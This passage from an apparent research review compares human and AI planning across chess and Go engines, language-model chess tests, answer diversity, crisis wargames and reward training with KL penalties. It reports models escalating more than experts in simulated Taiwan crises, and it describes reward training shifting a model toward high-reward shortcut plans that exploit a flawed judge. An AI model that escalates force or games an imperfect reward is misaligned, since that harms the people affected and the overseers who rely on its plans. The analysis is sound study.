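The network for 1900-rated players matched 53.2% of their moves without search. With 50 tries per move, it matched 54.3% at c = 2 and 52.4% at c = 0.5. For 1100-rated players, the best setting raised the match rate by only 0.2 points, and c = 0.5 lowered it by almost 4. In Go, search raised the match rate for professionals from 57.8% to 58.5%. Jacob and colleagues also found that, after an adjustment to the output, search improved the fit to the whole distribution of moves. So a little search helps these networks match human play, but too much makes the match worse, and the best amount grows with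 the player's skill. This fits the evidence from four-in-a-row that people look further ahead as they gain experience.

Allie searches more in positions where it predicts a person would think for longer. This hardly changed its overall match rate, although it raised it for players rated 2300 and above. The effect on results was much larger. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed like a player rated 2136 without search and 2528 with it. The match rate barely reflects this improvement, partly because it averages over players of all levels, and also because it counts every move equally even though one blunder can lose a game. Outside games, too, a machine could make nearly the same plans as people on average and still get much worse results because of a few rare ones.

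Carlson kept the search separate from the human model. His program takes the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gives the highest probability, scores them with Stockfish, and trains a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using the scores. Even for players rated above 3000, those 16 moves include the one the person played 99.7% of the time. For players rated below 2800, the program improved on Maia-3 by less than 1%. Above 3000, it reduced the loss by 22% and raised the match rate from 61% to 68% when it was also given the players' identities.

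To see how much of this came from the search, he trained two smaller versions that differed only in whether they received Stockfish's scores. The scores reduced the loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. They helped most in positions where Maia-3's top-ranked move was a tactical mistake and the player avoided it, which suggests the player had calculated what would follow.

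Undetected engine use could also explain why Stockfish's scores help predict the moves of players rated above 3000. Carlson removed engines and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, which together made up at least three-quarters of the raw data above that rating, but players whose engine use was never detected could remain. His results from Go make this less likely to be the full explanation. Search scores did not improve predictions of strong amateurs' moves, but they improved predictions of professionals' moves by about 2%, both in 2025 and in 2014–15, before professionals had any superhuman program to consult. The chess result for the very top players is still based on 105 players and one single-author preprint.

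### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a network that started from weights learned by predicting human experts' moves, as Kuperwajs and colleagues explain. Self-play then improved the network, and search helped AlphaGo choose moves. In the second game against Lee, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play so early. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo put the chance of a person playing this move at about one in ten thousand. Reward and search had led it to choose a plan that it had correctly rated as very unlikely for a person. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally unlikely, so the human distribution also contains rare and excellent plans.

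Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. They gave it only the rules and had it play itself, starting from random moves. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero still predicted roughly half of them and was better at predicting who would win.

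AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of the Go knowledge that people had worked out over centuries, including standard tactics, ways to keep a group of stones alive, and several *joseki*, corner sequences that both sides consider fair. It later replaced some of these joseki with variations that professionals did not play. Human beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

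Some human plans are therefore common because they work, and a planner without human culture or biology will find them too. This is the effect of conditioning on success described in section 1, where planners with different priors move towards the same plans when the goal is demanding. It also helps explain why chess engines match strong players better than weak ones. Other human plans were conventions that lasted because nobody had found anything better. The comparison supports Cannell's view that a shared world pushes learners towards similar solutions, but the convergence is incomplete. Jacob and colleagues note that people often find such programs' play hard to understand, even when they can query a program's analysis.

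### What people learned from the machines

Go players soon began to copy the programs. For example, professionals had long thought it was a mistake to invade an occupied corner early in the game at the point three lines from each edge, but the move became common among them once strong programs played it.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They rated the quality of each move with a superhuman program, and counted a move as new if it did not appear in earlier games in their data. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals' moves improved. New moves became more frequent and tended to be better than earlier new moves had been. Players who memorized programs' recommendations would also seem to improve by this measure, so these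 trends alone don't show how much the players understood.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess concepts from AlphaZero to human players. They looked for concepts as directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished its preferred lines of play from worse ones. They kept the concepts that helped another network choose AlphaZero's moves and that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set.

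Practice with this kind of puzzle may account for some of the improvement, and four people are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The method discarded any concept that it could not teach to another network, so the result shows only that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas.

Even so, these changes happened far too quickly for biology to explain them. Players had avoided the corner invasion for generations, but they learned to consider it within a few years. This fits the research on what comes to mind, which finds that people think of an option partly because of the value they remember it having. Strong programs gave players new evidence about that value. A plan may therefore be very rare among people because of their history, and it can become common once they see it work.

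The distribution of human plans also changes. If people adopt machines' plans, the distance between the two distributions can shrink without any change in the machines. Researchers comparing human and machine plans therefore need to report when the people made theirs. But people can learn from a program more easily in Go than in most of life, because players can try a new move dozens of times in a week and see whether it wins.

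### Language models in unfamiliar positions

A language model that has read about chess can reproduce familiar moves without being able to work out new ones. Chen and colleagues chose four-in-a-row partly for this reason. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with 1,500 positions, 500 of each of these kinds:

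- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by masters, mostly in well-known openings.
- Nearby positions came from ten random legal moves by each side. None of them occurred in the database, but they still resembled ordinary games.
- Unfamiliar positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Most could hardly arise in a real game.

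The researchers asked three generations of GPT, a Claude model and a Gemini model for the strongest move in each position. They used Stockfish to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, and gave illegal moves the maximum penalty.

Every model did worse as positions became less familiar. In unfamiliar positions, models with little or no reasoning played about as badly as a program that picks legal moves at random. Illegal moves also became much more common, although the rules are the same in every position. Newer models played better, but progress was slower in unfamiliar positions. Reasoning before answering also helped, but each token of reasoning brought a smaller relative benefit in unfamiliar positions.

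The illegal moves are the strongest part of this evidence, because a player who knows how a bishop moves should be able to move it legally in an unfamiliar position. The quality of the moves is harder to interpret. Random positions are often very unequal, so one move can win or lose a great deal, and Pleiss and colleagues compared the models with random play and with Leela, not with people. Human experts also depend on familiar patterns. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which chess players reconstructed real positions from memory better than scrambled ones. A person would probably still find legal moves in a scrambled position, but might not find good ones.

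Allie shows that training on human games can teach the rules well. In games of random moves, its most probable move was legal 99.9% of the time, and 96.6% when the king was in check. These games are an easier test than the unfamiliar positions because they are more like the nearby ones. Allie started from the weights of an older language model, GPT-2, but then trained only on chess games, whereas a general-purpose language model has to learn chess from a small part of its training text.

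A model's closeness to people on familiar problems is weak evidence about how it plans on unfamiliar ones. GPT-3.5 predicted people's moves well in ordinary games, but the language models that Pleiss and colleagues tested lost much of their ability when the pieces were in unusual places. These results suggest that a language model that does little reasoning might pursue the unprecedented goals in Bensinger's argument with plans that are neither humanlike nor effective. They are weaker evidence about a system that reasons at length or has been trained for reward on such goals.

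### From games to open-ended plans

Chess gives every player the same goal, so when Leela and a person choose different moves, they differ only in how they pursue it. People who plan a career or a company differ in both their goals and their methods, and a machine could differ from them in both ways too. Agreement about good chess moves therefore can't show that a network would share anyone's goals outside the game.

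The rules also determine the options. A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, so a program can consider all of them, and a list of 16 moves is enough to include almost anything a strong player will do. Someone who wants to start a company has no such list, so they think of a few options and miss the rest. This early stage of planning plays a much smaller part in chess than in life, and it is where culture seems to have the most influence.

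Self-play requires playing millions of games and knowing for certain who won each one. AlphaGo Zero could give up a human convention because something else worked better in its own games. Nobody can run a business or negotiate a treaty millions of times under the same conditions, so a system that plans such things has to rely more on human examples, or on a simulation or a judge that may be wrong. Human examples might keep its plans closer to human ones, but a simulation or judge might reward plans that succeed only by exploiting its errors.

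An unfamiliar move in Go can't do anything worse than lose the game. The rules exclude bribing the referee or taking over the opponent's computer, so a program that searches for the strongest legal move never has to choose between winning and leaving people unharmed. Instrumental convergence concerns resources and threats outside such rules, so board-game experiments can't measure how often a planner would seek those resources or try to remove those threats.

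## How closely language models match people on open-ended plans

Researchers can compare people and language models on open-ended problems by their most typical answers or by the whole spread of their answers. A model can match people on one of these measures but not the other.

### The typical answer and the spread of answers

Suppose a neighbor plays loud music at night. Researchers ask many people what they would do about it, and put the same question to two language models many times. In this invented example, the answers are as follows:

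| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the neighbor to turn it down | 50% | 88% | 5% |
| Put in earplugs | 30% | 11% | 15% |
| Complain to the landlord | 15% | 0.7% | 30% |
| Play louder music | 5% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Chance that two answers agree | 37% | 79% | 37% |
| Total variation distance from people | – | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Model A ranks the plans in the same order as people do, but its percentages are the human ones raised to the fourth power and rescaled to add up to 100%. If each plan were a single token, a model that matched people exactly at temperature 1 would give these percentages at temperature 0.25. About 150 people in a thousand would complain to the landlord, compared with 7 of model A's answers in a thousand. Anyone who compared only the most common answers would miss this difference, because those answers match.

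Model B has the opposite fault. Two of its answers agree as often as two people's answers do, so a measure of variety would not distinguish it from people. But it usually recommends playing louder music, which people do not usually recommend.

### Blocking the common answers

A language model can produce a good plan for washing dishes by repeating one of the many it has read. In *Structured, flexible, and robust* (2022), Collins, Wong and colleagues tested what happens when the usual plans are not allowed. They wrote 28 goals, from cleaning dirty dishes to getting a sofa onto the roof of a house, and collected ten plans for each from people online. An expert listed the concrete nouns in these plans. A second group received the same goals but could not use the most common noun for each goal. For example, they had to clean the dishes without soap. A third group could not use any of the listed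 nouns, which also ruled out water, sponges and dishwashers. Each group had 40 people, and another 120 did a similar task in which they explained surprising events.

The researchers gave the same problems to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, along with 12 examples of goals and human plans. They discarded its answers with the worst language errors. People who did not know where the answers came from then rated them from 1 to 7.

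The human plans scored higher in all three conditions. Blocking the common answers lowered both sets of ratings, but GPT-3's fell more at each step. GPT-3 also did worse, relative to people, on goals that were already unusual. When the usual ways of getting the sofa onto the roof were blocked, one person proposed a large wooden ramp with a platform every five feet, which raters gave an average of 5.0. GPT-3 proposed finding a car with a hydraulic lift and putting the sofa in the car, which got 2.8.

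GPT-3 is too old for its low scores to indicate how the models of 2026 would do, but the design is still useful because it shows what a planner does when its most common plan is ruled out. Suppose that nobody in the invented example may talk to the neighbor, and that people and model A choose among their remaining plans in the same proportions as before. People would then choose earplugs 60% of the time and the landlord 30%, while model A would choose earplugs 94% of the time and the landlord 6%. Collins and colleagues did not make this comparison. They measured how good the plans were, not how often each one came up, so a model could get excellent ratings with plans that no person would think of.

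They also divided the work between a language model, Codex, which translated a goal into a formal language, and an ordinary search program, which then found the plan. On simple tasks that involved stacking household objects, this combination did much better than GPT-Neo, a language model that wrote its plans directly and solved none of the most constrained problems. But a planner can be more reliable without being more like people, as was the case with the Expert Gamer in unfamiliar board games.

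### Writing a plan at a human level of detail

Plans also differ in which steps they spell out. In *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs*, Porfirio, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) tried to turn a request to a household robot into the list of steps a person would have written. They started with 207 action sequences that online workers had written for tasks such as getting the mail, and kept the 40 that suited the comparison. The researchers wrote two short summaries of each sequence and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a third. They then had a language model turn each summary back into a sequence of actions.

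Two measures compare a person's sequence of actions with a model's. The first counts the actions that appear in only one of the two sequences, regardless of order. The second counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. If a person writes "find roommate, speak, put down phone" and a model writes "speak, find roommate, put down phone", the first measure is 0 and the second is 2.

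A third measure compares the results of carrying out the two plans:

similarity = 1 - |F_h - F_m| / |F_h - I|

I is the initial state of the home, F_h is its state after the human plan, and F_m is its state after the model's plan. The bars denote the number of differences between two states. A score of 1 means both plans have the same result, and 0 means the model's result differs from the person's as much as the initial state does.

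Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model, generally came closest to the human sequences. It did significantly better than Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, on both measures of actions. It also came significantly closer to the human results than two small models that the researchers had fine-tuned on household plans. Even these small models usually brought the home closer to the state the person had wanted. All the models' plans differed in length from human plans by about the same amount.

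A sequence of plausible human actions can still fail to achieve its purpose. In one example output for the request "Find your roommate and tell them they have a phone call", the robot walks to the roommate, picks up the phone, points at it and announces "I found my phone!"

This experiment tests whether a model can fill in a plan more than whether it would choose the same plan as the person, because the summaries already contained much of what the person had decided. Porfirio and colleagues also compared each output only with the sequence behind its summary, not with the variation between people who had the same task. A model's plan that differs from one person's by four actions might be unusual, or it might be as close as most other people's plans are. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

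### Training a model on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 language model from Meta, to predict people's responses in 160 psychology experiments. They described each experiment in words, and the full dataset contained more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people. The fine-tuning left the original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They called the resulting model Centaur.

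The table shows the average loss on people's actual responses, in natural logarithms. Lower numbers are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual response a probability of about 64%, and a loss of 0.58 to about 56%. The new story replaced the two-step task's usual spaceships with magic carpets. In the third test, people chose repeatedly among three options with uncertain rewards, while Centaur had trained on similar tasks with two options or more than three. The specialized models are formulas that psychologists developed for particular kinds of task. Centaur predicted choices better than these models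 did in all but one of the familiar experiments.

Without any fine-tuning, Llama did almost as well as the specialized models on familiar experiments. This partly supports the argument that models learn human habits of choice from human text. However, the models also received each participant's earlier choices, so they could pick up some of that person's habits during the experiment.

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's behavior varies as people's does, by having it play through whole experiments based on its own earlier choices. In the two-step task, its simulated participants ranged from pure habit to pure planning, as people do. So a language model can reproduce both the average behavior of a population and the differences within it, at least after training on a great many choices in similar tasks.

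Much of the criticism concerns what Centaur's success shows about the mind. A preprint called it the first true unified model of human cognition, a claim the published version toned down. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behavior without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a comparison of outputs alone could rate a system that thinks and one that doesn't as equivalent. Binz and colleagues do offer some internal evidence, since fine-tuning made the model's activity better at predicting people's brain activity. But such comparisons have the same weakness as the earlier brain studies of language models, because different processes can produce activity that predicts the same recordings.

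The critics' point matters for choices unlike any in the training data, but it does not count against Centaur as a predictor of how often people make each choice. The tests with new stories and subjects reduce this worry but cannot remove it, because they are still psychology experiments with a question and a limited set of responses. Most of Centaur's training data also comes from such experiments, so the participants rarely had to come up with options themselves.

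### How much open-ended answers vary

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from 25 language models. They used another program to convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of answers, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

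When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

These figures are hard to interpret without human answers, because people who respond to the same request also write about the same subject. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but only as a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison, with pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. They found that 20% to 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often,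 so the sameness was real but smaller than it had seemed.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example with 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models compared it to a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one about rivers and the other about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant comparison and 36 less common ones, including a pickpocket and a glacier, though many of the rare ones appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors.

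Among the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor for time, 85% used the river. The effective number of metaphors was 1.86, where 2 means as much variety as two equally common metaphors. This number is e raised to the entropy of the shares, with entropy in natural logarithms. In the noisy neighbor example, it is 3.1 for people and 1.5 for model A. The study did not ask people for metaphors, and their effective number for time could also be low, since time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

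Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, did compare models with people. They gave 390 requests in 13 languages to 23 models with publicly available weights, from families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3 that date from 2024 and 2025. For each request they also had about three answers that volunteers had written for an earlier project. The average similarities were:

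| Answers to the same request | Similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the last, because one person asked 50 times might also repeat themselves. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and the models were still more alike in all 13 languages except Basque. A few very small models seemed varied in some languages only because they wrote nonsense.

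The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, which could have distorted the comparison. Davey and colleagues therefore cut every answer to 500 characters and counted shared strings of four characters instead of using embeddings. By this measure, too, answers from the same model were more alike than answers from different people.

These results fit model A better than a model that copies human frequencies. They don't show how far the models' answers are from human ones, since the models' answers could all be the same and still match the most common human answer. Most of the answers also aren't plans, although 15% of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected asked for ideas, a task close to option generation in people.

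The cause of the sameness is less clear. Davey and colleagues found that models varied less in languages they handled better. They speculate that the more varied families, OLMo 2 and Mistral, had received less of the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But those families also differ from the rest in many other ways. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar pattern in earlier research on economic games, where language models look human in aggregate but become more deterministic as they get more capable. To separate the effect of later training from that of ability, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after that training.

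Users can recover some variety. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method called min-p at a temperature of 2, but 81% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.7. They concluded that changes to training were an important part of the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may not add variety, and they found that changing the prompt reliably does. Unusual answers already appear occasionally under the ordinary prompt, so a different prompt can make them more common. But none of this shows that the extra answers come up as often as they do among people. A prompt that asks for unusual ideas could make model A more like model B.

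### Experts and models in simulated crises

Crisis simulations come closer to the kind of planning that worries people about AI, because players can choose to use force. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a game in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in an imaginary confrontation with China near Taiwan. They first set rules for the use of force, then chose a response after an American AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The game offered 21 actions, which teams could combine. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also simulated teams of players in the same game.

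GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, sizable differences could have gone undetected. All three models were more likely than the experts to tell crews to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon to select targets automatically. In the second part, all three increased domestic weapons production more often than the experts did.

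A model can match how often people choose each action without matching their plans. Suppose half the human teams impose sanctions, the other half send ships, and no team does both. A model that does both in half its games and neither in the rest matches the frequency of each action but never produces a plan that a human team chose. Lamparth and colleagues compared whole combinations of actions and found considerable overlap between models and experts, but only after compressing the 21 actions into two dimensions.

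Human teams that had acted to calm the situation in the first part still chose aggressive actions in the second part 65% of the time. The figure was 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

Some of the variety in human plans comes from differences between people, which the models reproduced poorly. Lamparth and colleagues described every player on a simulated team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in what the teams did. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when prompted to argue. Other research has found that models can imitate the survey answers of different groups when given a description of each group. Imitating people's opinions may therefore be easier than working out how those opinions would change a team's plan.

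The prompt could matter more than the players' personalities. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Having the models write out a discussion before choosing made their plans more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, but all three models then chose too many actions.

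Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, found similarly large effects in another game, in which Mistral 7B, a small model, played eight countries over 14 days. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before it acted reduced the average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 reduced the average score by 48% and made outcomes less varied. Elbaum and Panter had no human players, so they could not tell which setting was closest to people.

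Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another. No model gave in or withdrew, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. The study covered only 21 games, again with no human players.

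In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared university students, who were not experts, with six models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. Groups of students represented countries or organizations in four simulated crises, three international and one about a wildfire in the United States. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six options.

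In the first round, the models agreed with the students between 25% and 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude closest. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Choosing at random among three to six options would give between 17% and 33%, so the models matched the students little better than chance in that round. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. In their reasons, the models mostly emphasized stability and cooperation.

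Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people diverge as a crisis becomes more complicated, but the design allows simpler explanations. The wildfire simulation had the highest agreement but only one round, so its absence would lower the second-round figure even if agreement in the other simulations stayed the same. The students also learned and discussed the first-round results before choosing again, whereas the prompt asked each model for both rounds in a single answer, so the models may have been responding to a different situation.

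The study also had only one group of students for each role, so it could not measure how much human choices vary. If a second group would have agreed with the first only half the time, 54% would be as close as a model could be expected to get. Lamparth and colleagues had enough teams to estimate that variation, but they used models from 2024 and earlier. Neither Payne nor Solopova and colleagues repeated Lamparth's game with newer models.

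## What reward training does to plans learned from people

Developers pretrain current language models on human text and then train them on reward. Pretraining moves a model towards the frequencies of written human plans, but reward training makes high-scoring plans more frequent whether or not people would make them. How far the model moves from human plans depends on the rewards, how strongly developers keep it close to its starting point, and which plans it tries.

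### The optimum with a KL penalty

To limit the change, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reward training. The quantity to maximize is then

average reward - β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(plan) is the trained model's probability of producing a plan, π_ref(plan) is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence uses natural logarithms.

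*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best distribution in a few lines. Giving a plan slightly more probability changes the total at a rate of r(plan) - β × (log(π(plan) / π_ref(plan)) + 1), where r(plan) is the plan's reward. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every plan, because otherwise moving some probability from one plan to another would raise the total. Solving for π gives

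π(plan) ∝ π_ref(plan) × exp(r(plan) / β)

Suppose the reference model makes a human-like plan 99% of the time and takes a shortcut 1% of the time. The human-like plan earns a reward of 1 and the shortcut earns 3.

| β | Weight of the human-like plan | Weight of the shortcut | Shortcut's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 × e^1 = 2.69 | 0.01 × e^3 = 0.20 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 × e^2 = 7.32 | 0.01 × e^6 = 4.03 | 36% |
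| 0.25 | 0.99 × e^4 = 54.1 | 0.01 × e^12 = 1,628 | 97% |

A model that always took the shortcut would have a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from the reference model. At β = 1 the penalty for this divergence is larger than the two extra points of reward, but at β = 0.25 it is only about 1.2.

The model in this example starts and ends with the same two plans, both of which people make, but at β = 0.25 its total variation distance from the reference model is 0.96. Kokotajlo's claim is about how often a machine makes each plan, so reward training could make the claim true even if people had already made every plan the machine made.

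The formula resembles the rule for conditioning on success, with exp(r/β) in place of the probability that a plan succeeds. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that training with this penalty approximates a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and β is close to zero, the failed plans disappear and the successful ones keep their relative frequencies. The formula is much older in physics, where it is called the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

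Real training often fails to keep correct answers in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β pushes real models towards a few correct outputs instead of the full range. A model that writes one token at a time can learn to repeat a single correct answer much more easily than it can learn to give every correct answer its original share. This might be one reason assistants give similar answers.

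The formula also fails when applied to events the model doesn't control. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a system with only one possible action, after which a fair coin decides whether it earns 1 or 0. Applied to the whole sequence of events, the formula with β = 1 raises the chance of earning 1 to e / (1 + e), or 73%, although the system can't affect the coin. The formula therefore suits a written plan better than a long task in which other people and computers respond.

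The KL penalty may matter less in practice than it does in the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping training once the model had moved a certain distance from its starting point. Some developers leave the penalty out.

### Plans that the model never tries

The formula multiplies each plan's reference probability, so a plan that starts at zero stays at zero. Language models don't give any plan a probability of exactly zero, so a small enough β could in principle make any high-reward plan common. At β = 0.04, the shortcut's two extra points would multiply its odds by e^50, which could raise a plan's probability from 10^(-20) to about 98%.

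Real training can't do this directly, because the model learns only from what it tries. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, and training makes those 4 more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the rewards don't make any answer more or less likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the problems on which the model most needs a new method.

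But a real model can also reach new plans in a way the formula leaves out. The formula treats each plan's probability as a separate quantity, whereas a network computes all of them with the same weights, so rewarding one plan changes the probabilities of others. Suppose a plan consists of three unusual steps, each with an independent probability of 1%, so that the whole plan has a probability of one in a million. If training on easier tasks rewards the steps separately and raises each to 50%, the whole plan's probability rises to 12.5%, although the model has never been rewarded for the whole plan.

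### Whether reward training adds solutions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reward training gives a model new solutions or only makes it produce the base model's solutions more often. The base model is the model before reward training. In the training they studied, a program checks whether an answer is right. They gave the base model and the trained model k tries at each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one try was correct, a measure called pass@k.

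Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of its tries and another in 2%, and reward training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Averaged over the two problems, the trained model succeeds on 45% of single tries and the base model on 3.5%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

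Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better at k = 1 in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of math problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Adding a weak KL penalty for moving away from the base model left single-try accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so the penalty didn't preserve the base model's rarer solutions.

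A model can also guess a right answer after faulty reasoning, and is more likely to do so at least once over many tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning for 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Lucky guesses are very unlikely in programming, where a solution must pass every test.

They then used perplexity to check whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token, so a low value means that the base model predicted the text well. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, but this check covered only two problems. Because perplexity is based on an average, it can also be low when the base model would be unlikely to make a few important choices. If the base model gives every token a probability of 90%,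 the perplexity is 1.11. If it instead gives one token in 25 a probability of only 5%, the perplexity rises to just 1.25.

A few such choices seem to account for much of the improvement. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small model before and after reward training on 120 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high school students. Training raised its single-try accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These tokens made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% alone.

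They also tested whether simply exaggerating the base model's probabilities would have the same effect. Their method aims to raise the probability of each whole response to the fourth power and rescale, as model A did to the human percentages in the noisy neighbor example. This helped by 2 to 4 percentage points on easier problems but gave no consistent benefit on AIME, so reward training had done more than make common solutions more common. But the base model wrote the other 96% of the text, so it could carry out most of a solution once the trained model had made a few decisions.

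In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report that reward training raised their model's single-try accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge. This is reasonable for the 94.5% of problems it could solve within 256 tries before training, but the rise in pass@256 goes against the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

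### Solutions that the base model did not find

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, give the clearest evidence that reward training can add solutions. They built programming puzzles from an old computer game about sorting robots, and invented a new programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen the solutions in its training text. On one family of 100 test puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights solved none, even with 128 tries at each.

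Ordinary reward training failed because the model produced no correct programs to reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. After this stage, the model wrote a fully correct program less than 1% of the time, but that was often enough for training to continue with a reward only for full success. The success rate barely changed for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved the whole family of problems.

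In practice, a solution is new if nobody would see it in thousands of tries from the base model. A defender of the other view could argue that the base model had the solution all along at some tiny probability, since a rate of one in 5,000 could still produce no successes in 12,800 tries. But as the number of tries grows, that argument applies to every model and every solution. Yue and colleagues themselves note that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct answer.

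Much of the other evidence for new solutions involves new combinations of familiar skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7, a player can reach 40 with (3 + 5) × (7 - 2), which has two parts of equal size, or 30 with 3 × (5 + (7 - 2)), which has nested parts. After reward training, models solved puzzles using solution shapes that did not appear in training, though they still had trouble with shapes in which most of the calculation is in the right-hand part.

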